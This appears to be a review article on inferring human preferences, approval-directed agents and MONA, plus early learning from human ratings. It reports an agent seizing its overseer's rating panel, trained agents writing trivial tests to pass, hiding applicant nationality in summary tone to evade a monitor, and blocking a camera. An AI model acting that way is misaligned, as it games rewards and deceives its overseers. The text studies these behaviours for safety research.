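In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano imagined a program with perfect data and unlimited computing power. The program has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was "wide open".

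The table specifies everything she will do, including how she would answer questions about her goals. But a machine that copies the table will do exactly as well as she does, and will repeat her errors. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to correct, and the table doesn't label them.

When a woman loses at chess to her young daughter, the table predicts every losing move but doesn't show whether she meant to lose. If the moves were blunders, a helpful machine would suggest better ones, but if she was letting her daughter win, those suggestions would spoil the game. Asking her wouldn't settle the question, because her answer would be another entry in the table, and people sometimes falsely claim to have lost on purpose.

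Christiano called the model of human error "the main affair" rather than an afterthought because the usual way to improve a model, making its predictions more accurate, can't help in his example, where the predictions are already perfect. He also doubted that a person is a rational agent with noise added. Evolution shaped human decisions for reproduction, so a principled search for what the brain optimizes might well return "reproductive success", which is not what anyone wants a machine to pursue for them.

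He still considered goal inference a particularly promising approach to AI safety because researchers could build and test such systems immediately. He agreed that simple models of human error work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

The argument also applies to the program by Evans and colleagues, which treats the undiscounted utilities as what Alice wants and the discounting as her mistake. That is usually a sensible way to interpret a broken plan. But Alice may love donuts and set out for the cafe only because she feels she ought to. Her route would look the same, and the researchers' choice of model rules out this interpretation before the program processes any data.

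### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) argued that this principle doesn't solve Christiano's problem.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all of her rationality and biases. A pair explains her policy $\pi$ if

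$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function at all satisfies this for some planner, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$. If Alice ends up eating donuts, all of these pairs predict it:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly but gives in to temptation | Prefers the cafe |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |
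| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |
| Does what Alice does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Only the first of these looks like an explanation, and Mindermann and Armstrong called the others degenerate. They used a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals to show how much regret this ambiguity could cause, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return an agent actually gets. If an agent has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever it does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

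Occam's razor does not rule out the degenerate pairs, because they are close to the simplest possible. Mindermann and Armstrong measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose the shortest program that produces Alice's policy is a million bits long. The program for a pair that explains the policy can't be much shorter, because anyone who has the pair can compute the policy from it. A degenerate pair needs only the policy plus a few fixed instructions, such as "reward 1 for doing this", so its program might be 1,000,100 bits long.

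The other half of the argument is that the sensible pair is much longer. They could not prove this and labelled it a conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible pair has to specify exactly how each bias works. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to quantify this effect and classify it as an error, while treating a higher price for better chocolate as a preference. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change her mind when the order of the questions changes.

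This part isn't convincing as it stands. If tastes and biases really produce Alice's behaviour, the sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Physics also allows a degenerate theory, in which the universe starts empty and the only "law" is a list of everything that ever happens, but few physicists would give up Occam's razor because of it. NIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published the reviews. One reviewer objected that the draft did not justify its complexity assumption, and raised the score after reading the reply. Another complained that a paper about human behaviour included no experiment with humans.

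A different part of the argument holds up better. Take the sensible pair and reverse both halves, so that Alice hates what she seemed to love and plans to get as little of it as possible:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Whether or not the conjecture holds, the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour and is at most a few instructions longer. If the program gave the two pairs equal weight, their rewards would cancel out and it would have no reason to help Alice with anything. A difference of a few bits would favour the shorter pair, but which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, and a language built around minimizing costs might make the wrong one shorter.

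The comparison with physics also has a limit. A physicist predicting an eclipse needs only a theory that predicts correctly, and every pair in the table predicts Alice's choices correctly. But a machine meant to improve on those choices needs the right split between planner and reward.

People make this split every day and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Designers would have to give a machine similar assumptions. Evans and colleagues' method works despite the result because they supplied such an assumption, that discounting is a bias. Brain scans would add evidence, but someone would still have to say which processes in the brain count as values.

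### Ambitious and narrow value learning

One response to people's mistakes and inconsistencies is to learn less about what they want. Christiano distinguished two versions of value learning in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital. An ambitious value learner works out what a person wants in the very long term, well enough to continue pursuing her goals after her death. It may do things over months or years that she would never have chosen, because it judges that they serve her deeper values. A narrow value learner works out what she is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and corrects only what she would recognize as an error.

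The narrow version avoids much of the difficulty. The machine doesn't have to decide how she should weigh her own welfare against other people's, or which kinds of creatures matter. Where her preferences are inconsistent, it only has to do as well as she would. The obvious objection is that a very capable machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. Christiano accepted this but thought narrow learning would achieve more than it first appears to.

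He gave three reasons. First, some short-term goals, such as staying in control of one's AI systems and better understanding one's own wishes, are useful for almost any purpose, so a machine could pursue them with all its ability and leave the final aims to its user. Second, the machine could help the user deliberate by removing mistakes she would recognize, so that she could reach her own conclusions about the larger questions. Third, people with good assistants might be able to make very sophisticated plans themselves.

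Learning short-term goals is more practical, but those goals can also be mistaken. Alice's short-term goal is the cafe when she sets out and donuts when she reaches the store. Whether she would recognize the donuts as a mistake may depend on whether someone asks her before lunch or during it. Short-term goals can also stop making sense when conditions change. A machine that has learned that its user values dollars should stop collecting them if the currency collapses, but to do so it must also have learned something about what the user wanted them for. Christiano wrote that the relationship between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems was not well understood.

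### Research in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relies on assumptions about how people go wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), study a person who chooses badly at first because she is still learning. In one version, she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss relative to the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. If her total loss relative to that strategy is $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ choices, the average is 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. In the other version, her behaviour gradually approaches the noisy but nearly optimal behaviour that standard IRL assumes. For each version, the paper either proves guarantees for methods of inferring her reward or shows that such guarantees are impossible.

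This covers the mistakes people make while learning, which are common and which hyperbolic discounting doesn't cover. These mistakes are easier to deal with because they fade. A bias that never fades, like Alice's weakness for donuts, violates the assumption that mistakes fade.

Sometimes a person makes no mistake and still has no single ranking to infer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that those who collect preference data often force people to choose between options they find incomparable. Suppose job X scores 10 for pay and 2 for free time, while job Y scores 4 and 6. If the person has to pick one, she may combine the two scores with a weight $w$ on pay, and she will choose X whenever

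$$10w + 2(1-w) > 4w + 6(1-w), \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 0.4$$

If the weight a person gives to one consideration varies between 0.3 and 0.5 from day to day, her choices will look like random errors around a fixed preference. An observer who fits a rationality parameter to those choices will conclude that she is careless about a choice she may have considered carefully.

Groups raise a further problem, which matters because developers usually combine ratings from many people. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function that matched these majorities would need

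$$r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$$

which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences only if they contain no such cycle. A better model of human error would not remove the cycle, because each of the three people is perfectly consistent.

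## Agents that choose the action their overseer would approve of

In value learning, a machine works out what people want and then pursues it. In December 2014, Christiano proposed an alternative in which the machine takes whichever action a person would rate highest after thinking about it. Nobody has to write a program that separates her mistakes from her values, because she can correct her mistakes as she thinks. But the machine depends on her ratings, so most arguments about the proposal concern what happens when those ratings are poor.

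### The steering problem

The proposal was one answer to a question that Christiano posed the same year in *The steering problem*, on Arbital. AI researchers mostly try to reproduce human abilities, such as predicting and planning. Christiano asked what a programmer should do with those abilities once she has them. Suppose she has black boxes (components she can use but not look inside) with the abilities of a particular person, Hugh. Can she write a program that is as useful as Hugh would be if he wanted to help?

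In Christiano's definitions, one kind of box assigns a probability to any statement and never does predictably worse than Hugh. Another learns from labelled examples as well as he does on average, and a third earns as much reward as he would in the same situation. A program is as useful as Hugh for a task if people could rebuild any project that relies on copies of him so that it relies on the program instead, without needing much more time, computation or human labour. Even a box that runs any algorithm instantly doesn't obviously solve the problem, because the programmer still has to specify what it should compute.

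His example was an AI that organizes an academic conference. Nobody can write down everything that makes a conference good. If the AI maximizes people's satisfaction, someone has to measure it, and if the measure is a superficial survey, the AI will design the conference to score well on that survey. The AI could instead imitate good organizers, but then it could never do better than they do. It might also do much worse, because predicting an expert's decisions is difficult. Even if Bob is very clever, Alice may do worse by guessing what he would do than by using her own judgement.

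Christiano thought it was appropriate for people to keep making the decisions and use AI only as a tool while AI systems remained limited. But he concluded that human oversight would become too slow and expensive if, for example, a million people had to oversee a billion machines, or engineers had to oversee how individual Google searches were handled. He suggested asking instead which choice the overseer would most approve of. *The Steering Problem*, an abridged version from 2018, says that later essays superseded most of the original document.

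### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Christiano developed this suggestion in *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital. An AI called Arthur acts on behalf of Hugh, who is now the overseer. For each action $a$ it could take, Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give the action if he considered it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{Hugh}}(a)\big]$$

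Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions. $V_{\text{Hugh}}(a)$ is the rating he would give, and Arthur has to predict it.

A goal-directed agent chooses the action whose consequences have the highest expected utility. In chess, it makes the moves most likely to win, while Arthur, the approval-directed agent, makes the moves that his overseer, Hugh, would consider good. Hugh considers a move's consequences when he rates it, but only those he would foresee.

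Arthur is also different from an agent that maximizes the approval it receives. Suppose an agent can earn a rating of 0.8 every day by working honestly. Or it can spend today taking over the panel on which Hugh enters his ratings, which he would rate 0, and then give itself a 1 every day. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reinforcement learner compares these returns:

$$\text{honest work: } 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.648 + \dots = 8, \qquad \text{takeover: } 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$$

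It takes over the panel. Arthur compares 0.8 with 0 and works honestly, because it doesn't count future ratings.

### The weaker of the two

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Arthur won't play a brilliant chess move if Hugh would still consider it a blunder after long thought. If Hugh is a grandmaster but Arthur can't predict what he would say, Arthur can't benefit from his skill.

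Hugh might still prefer this to doing the work himself. He can oversee many copies of Arthur while he relaxes, because his ratings are mostly hypothetical. The hypothetical Hugh can also think for much longer than the real one, with help from powerful computers and many assistants.

Hugh can also rate very small steps. Instead of judging a chess move, he might judge each decision about which position to examine next. If Arthur makes billions of these decisions a second and Hugh would think carefully about each one, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

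Christiano also expected overseers to improve. Arthur could advise Hugh while Hugh rates actions, help him define a better overseer, or oversee its own successor. Christiano wrote that this only requires simple overseers to approve of moving to more powerful ones and to recognize appropriate improvements. Hugh can easily recognize an improvement in chess by watching the new player win, but improvements in economic policy advice are much harder to recognize because the results take years to appear and have many other causes.

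### Where the ratings come from

How would a programmer build Arthur? Christiano described three versions, which depend on what kind of black box she has.

The easiest version uses a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. For each action $a$, the programmer asks it how Hugh, the overseer, would rate $a$ from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. She then picks the action with the highest expected rating. To get a more capable overseer, she only has to describe one in the question. Chatbots now accept questions like this, but a fluent answer may still be a bad prediction of Hugh's rating.

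At the other extreme, the system understands only exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x", so the programmer must define Hugh and his considered judgement mathematically. Christiano had sketched such definitions. He was hesitant about them but found it promising that anyone could make progress in such an extreme case.

In the version closest to modern machine learning, the system can only learn from labeled examples. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval and records what it observes. Hugh can rate any action at any time, including those Arthur considered earlier but didn't take. Arthur then updates its predictions. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and wouldn't have used it in a high-stakes situation.

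Christiano argued that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate these ratings, and the example of the panel shows why. But the argument has a gap if Hugh enters his rating after Arthur acts, because Arthur could then take over the panel and use it to rate the takeover itself. The predicted rating for the takeover would be 1 instead of 0, which is higher than the 0.8 for honest work. Christiano noted that what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now, but he didn't work through this case. Hugh could prevent this problem by rating proposals before Arthur carries them out.

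In *The state of the steering problem*, on Arbital, Christiano assessed his progress. Given a system that could answer any precise question as well as a person, he thought he had a reasonable candidate solution, although it was hard to test and relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. For systems that learn from rewards or examples, he had a "superficially plausible" solution but little idea whether it would work. He later came to believe that people could apply the approach to systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a neural network's parameters.

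The same essay compares two ways to use human judgement. Inverse reinforcement learning examines how a person made a decision and tries to identify the errors. Under approval-direction, a judgement is a mistake only if the person would change it after enough thought and explanation. As a result, Arthur might know that Hugh is making a mistake and do what Hugh approves of anyway. Christiano found inverse reinforcement learning more intuitively appealing, but he didn't know how a program could recognize the errors.

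### A bridge that might collapse

Even a well-informed overseer can cause trouble by choosing the wrong rating scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur crosses, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action.

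Hugh should instead rate a crossing that ends in collapse very low and take off only a little for unnecessary caution. He might give 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for a detour and 0 for a collapse.

| Hugh's ratings | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the detour | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the other | $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$ | $0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$ | Cross |
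| 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for the detour, 0 for a collapse | $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$ | 0.995 | Detour |

If Hugh rates the detour $d$, Arthur crosses only when it thinks the chance of collapse is below $1-d$, which is 0.5% here. To choose $d$, Hugh has to decide how bad a collapse is compared with a delay. That comparison is a small piece of a utility function, so approval-direction doesn't completely remove the need to put numbers on outcomes.

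Alternatively, Hugh can rate an action by whether it was sensible given what Arthur knew, and rate crossing the bridge highly only if Arthur knew it was safe. This requires Hugh to understand what Arthur knows. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both methods. He also wanted Hugh to make Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it mistakenly thinks it knows.

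### Do small mistakes stay small?

Christiano claimed that approval-directed agents tend to "fail gracefully". If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent will do lazy work, and the overseer will soon notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, since people would correct the goal if they found out.

This argument is convincing for laziness but not for every mistake. The seemingly harmless practice of rating the best action 1 and every other action 0 makes Arthur drive across a bridge that may collapse. If Arthur crosses 100 bridges, each with an independent 1% chance of collapsing, the chance of at least one collapse is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. People could die even though Arthur has no hostile goal.

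Flawed ratings also become more dangerous as Arthur considers more options. Suppose one plan in a million is bad but would fool Hugh into rating it higher than any good plan. Arthur has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan if it considers 1,000 random plans, but it will almost certainly find one and choose it if it considers 10 million. About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital, Christiano acknowledged that merely looking at an optimized action might distort a person's judgement. He reported that some AI safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

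Christiano proposed making the internal decisions of the agent, Arthur, approval-directed too. A program that searches for flaws in the judgement of its overseer, Hugh, has to decide to search for them, and Hugh wouldn't approve of that decision. Christiano thought the most important follow-up question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without goals arising inside it.

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reported that Yudkowsky objected to his optimism about the robustness of "act-based" agents, which include approval-directed ones. The objection concerned the generalizations a program would form when predicting people. Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that an accurate model of approval would include all the ways to fool people, and an approval-directed agent like Arthur needs such a model.

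Another claimed advantage is that designers don't have to lock in their early decisions. A goal-directed AI that starts with the wrong goal or a bad theory of how to make decisions might never correct it. Arthur can change its reasoning, its design and even its overseer whenever Hugh would approve. It also remains approval-directed only as long as he approves of that, so its stability depends on Hugh's. This flexibility is useful if Hugh is sensible, but a manipulator would only need to persuade him once to hand over the role of overseer.

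If Hugh thought about a question for a very long time, he might also come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. Christiano preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. This is a sensible precaution, but it limits how much hypothetical reflection can raise Hugh's ability. More capable overseers could partly compensate, if people introduce them gradually enough to notice any change in values.

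### The comparison with goal-directed designs

Christiano saw the advantages more clearly by the time he wrote *Abstract approval-direction*. Much alignment theory concerned what it means to pursue a goal rationally, including how to assign initial probabilities and how to handle infinite values. He argued that an approval-directed agent might not need final answers to such questions, because the overseer would reject a repugnant action even if the best current theory recommended it.

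Christiano also thought that such an AI would cooperate with correction almost automatically. An AI might have reason to take apart its user's brain to learn about her preferences, but it can easily predict that she wouldn't approve. Likewise, if she would rate shutting down highest, the AI shuts down, even if it believes it could help her more by continuing. Yudkowsky had asked for this behaviour in 2013. Christiano admitted that the approach didn't explain how a machine should reason about its own possible errors, because it left that problem to the overseer.

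His best argument was that judging an action is much easier than judging a whole future. An overseer needs to know only what the AI knows to judge its action well enough to guide it, but to judge a possible future she might have to evaluate billions of years of history and societies unlike any that exist now.

Christiano illustrated this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. If the overseer has the same evidence, she gives A the higher rating. If she knows where the diamond is, the AI expects a 70% chance that she will approve of A. Her extra knowledge doesn't change the AI's choice, which is A in both cases. But if she lacks the evidence and thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the diamond, her ratings give the AI no reason to prefer A, even though its own evidence favors A.

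Judging an action is a more modest task, so people can do it and use their ratings as training data. Christiano wrote that this turned his scheme from something very speculative into "something we could literally build today". In 2015 he also proposed having people review only a small share of an agent's actions. The drawback is that real people have to do the reflecting. He imagined a person working with AI assistants for perhaps a week, and thought it was a big open question whether she would then know enough to evaluate the AI's decisions.

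Christiano acknowledged that programmers would still have to define "the user" and "reflection", and build something that reliably finds highly rated actions. He argued that goal-directed designs faced equally serious versions of these problems. If he was right, the problems are no reason to prefer goal-directed designs, but they could still prevent anyone from building an approval-directed agent.

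### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval in *MONA* (2025). They credited Christiano's 2014 essay with a similar conceptual target. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Taking over Hugh's panel and then entering high ratings is one such strategy.

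Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for all the reward that follows it. With MONA, the agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose

$$a_i = \arg\max_a\ \big[\,r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\,\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. To train a neural network this way, the researchers cut each episode into single steps, so reward from the second step can't reinforce the first. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. The overseer has to give this approval without looking at what the action actually led to.

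Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

Researchers tested the method, called MONA, in three environments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model rated whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the training reward but higher on better tests that neither agent had seen.

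The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. They believed this affected its learning in subtle ways.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had generated the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

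$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The ordinary agent scored higher than this, although its summaries almost never triggered a monitor that penalized references to nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom it was supposed to reject, more negatively than Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

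In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score and so rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone of its summaries, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce hidden messages, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused them.

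The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so delivering one box in 5 steps earns 0.95. Blocking the camera with a box and then delivering both boxes, in 15 steps total, earns 1.85. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

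The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already performed the task correctly, so the result shows that an agent can follow good approval, but not that people can provide it. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which made cheating more likely.

They also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary agents to collude on low prices. The agents explored collusion but never settled on it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

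### What MONA gives up

MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. For example, an agent in the programming environment could, in a single step, write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Designers have to make the steps small enough to evaluate accurately, which may be a severe restriction for a very capable agent.

MONA also reduces performance, because Christiano's limit still applies. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues thought an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move, since the overseer wouldn't see its value in advance.

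Even with this limit, the agent can outperform an expert. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each possible action, the MONA agent earns at least as much expected reward as the expert. This is because the agent picks the best available action at every step, while the expert may not. The overseer's ability to judge actions matters more than the ability to come up with them, and judging is often easier.

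The MONA paper didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. It advised developers to improve monitoring and correct bad behaviour as they found it, which works only while people can detect the behaviour. METR could still easily detect GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in 2026, so by this standard the advice still made sense.

The method also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues listed six possibilities, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

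| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well he could finish the task himself afterwards | The agent can't learn plans that he couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can't learn plans that he doesn't understand |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may count on a hack that he hasn't noticed |
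| Finishes the task himself in a simulator | The agent may nudge him into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Has the agent finish the task in the real world | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They tested something like the fourth possibility in the loan environment. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on how well the copy did. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. This is a serious practical problem because measuring results usually takes less effort than asking someone to predict them.

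*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval that comes from a learned model. In the data released with the original project, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the MONA agent's perfect approval with the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best agent with learned approval also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

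The safety result is hard to interpret because the agent was not competent at the task. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat by pushing in two. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original project, and ran most configurations only once. Heath noted that longer training might make it competent or bring the cheating back.

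## Training agents from human ratings and comparisons before 2015

By 2014, when Christiano proposed that an agent could act on predicted approval, engineers had been training simple agents on human judgements for years, mostly for reasons other than safety. Some wanted agents that learned from fewer attempts, or that people could teach without knowing how to program. Others had a task, such as grasping an object, for which nobody could write a reward that worked well.

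### Teaching with two keys

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a system called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the agent and presses one key when it does well and another when it does badly. The program learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the signal she would give for action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

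$$a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

If the program predicted a rating of 0.2 and the trainer presses the "good" key, worth 1, the error is 0.8, and the program adjusts the model to reduce the error. If she presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, because she may have stopped paying attention.

This is almost the rule that Christiano later gave his approval-directed agent, except that TAMER predicts a person's immediate reaction instead of her considered rating. Neither agent adds up future ratings. Knox and Stone left them out because a trainer already considers a move's long-term effects when she judges it, so TAMER doesn't have to work out which of its past moves led to a reward. Learning to predict her signals is then ordinary supervised learning.

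People take time to react, though, and by the time they give feedback the agent may have moved on to another action. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a weak simulated car has to rock back and forth between two slopes to get up a hill. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each key press referred to something that had happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. An action that began 0.45 seconds before the key press and ended 0.30 seconds before it would get $0.15/0.4$, or 37.5%, of the credit.

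Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris and 19 train agents on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. The Tetris trainers did two practice runs before the one that counted, and were told to expect about ten minutes of practice and 15 minutes for the experiment. By the third game, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. The four other learning methods cleared between zero and five lines by their third game, but the best of them reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

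The trainers produced a mediocre player very quickly, and most stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. On Mountain Car, the average trained agent earned more total reward over 20 attempts than either of two versions of a standard reinforcement learner, but the five worst trainers produced agents that did somewhat worse than the better version. Technical knowledge made no obvious difference, as the four Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

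### Scores from comparisons

Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. A trainer might praise a move in the first game but not in the fifth, although the move is just as good. One way to avoid this is to show a person two behaviours and ask which is better.

To learn from her answers, a program gives each behaviour a score $u$ and assumes that she usually prefers the higher one. In the logistic version, the probability that she prefers A to B is

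$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

For example:

$$u_A-u_B = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; P(A \succ B) \approx 73\%$$
$$u_A-u_B = 3 \;\Rightarrow\; P(A \succ B) \approx 95\%$$

This is the noisy choice model from inverse reinforcement learning, with two options and $\beta = 1$. Training adjusts the scores to make her actual answers as likely as possible. Each time she prefers A to B, it raises $u_A$ and lowers $u_B$, and the change is larger if the model gave that answer a low probability. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If she always prefers A, the best fit makes the gap infinite, so programs usually also penalize large scores.

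The program calculates scores from measurable features of behaviour, so that it can also score behaviours nobody has judged. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, did this for robots without using the logistic formula. They were interested in swarms of small robots, where an expert may recognize good behaviour in the swarm but not know how to reward each robot.

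Their program sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a run by $\mu$, the share of time spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum, $w^\top\mu$. The program looks for small weights that satisfy

$$w^\top\mu_i - w^\top\mu_j \ge 1$$

whenever the expert prefers run $i$ to run $j$, and it accepts some violations at a cost.

Suppose a robot moves freely for 80% of one run and is stuck against a wall for the other 20%. In a second run, it spends half its time in each state. If the expert prefers the first run, the smallest weights that fit are about 1.67 for moving freely and −1.67 for being stuck. The two runs then score 1 and 0, and a run the expert has never seen, with 90% free movement, would score 1.33.

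The robot then searches for a policy with a high score, with a bonus for behaviour unlike anything it has already demonstrated. It demonstrates the best one it finds, and the expert ranks it against the earlier ones. In a simulated maze, the robot needed 39 demonstrations on average to reach the goal, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate policy. The advantage was about tenfold when two simulated robots had to explore an arena while staying close together.

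The results depended heavily on the features used to score the robot's behaviour. When Akrour and colleagues calculated scores directly from the 121 weights of the robot's neural network, learning from preferences gave no speed-up in the maze, because a tiny change in the weights can completely change what the robot does. Preferences also didn't help on a four-by-four grid, where a program that only looked for new behaviour found the best route after about 20 demonstrations, while the preference learner needed about 30.

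### Choosing which comparisons to request

An expert's time is expensive, so the next step was to make each comparison more useful. In *APRIL* (2012), the same researchers considered all the weights consistent with the expert's answers so far. They chose the new run $x$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(w^\top\mu_x,\ w^\top\mu_{\text{best}})\big]$$

where $\mu_{\text{best}}$ describes the best run so far. The maximum is there because the agent can keep the old run if the expert dislikes the new one.

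Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and the best run so far scores 6 under both. Run X would score 10 under one and 1 under the other, while run Y would score 7 under both. Y has the higher average, 7 compared with 5.5, but the program shows X because it counts the better of the new run and the best run so far under each set of weights. That makes showing X worth $(10+6)/2 = 8$ and showing Y worth 7. Calculating this exactly is impractical with many features, so APRIL uses an approximation that lacks the exact method's guarantees.

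Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment task, in which it chose a patient's drug dose each month for a year. In both tasks, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two rounds for the cancer task and seven for Mountain Car, but it started with an expert demonstration, while APRIL had only the answers to yes-or-no questions.

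The comparisons in both papers covered whole runs, which can be tedious to watch. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short clips that start from the same state. In Mountain Car, each clip lasted ten steps. The expert has a target behaviour in mind and says which clip is closer to it. If $d_i$ is the expected distance between clip $i$ and what the target policy would do, then

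$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_j-d_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

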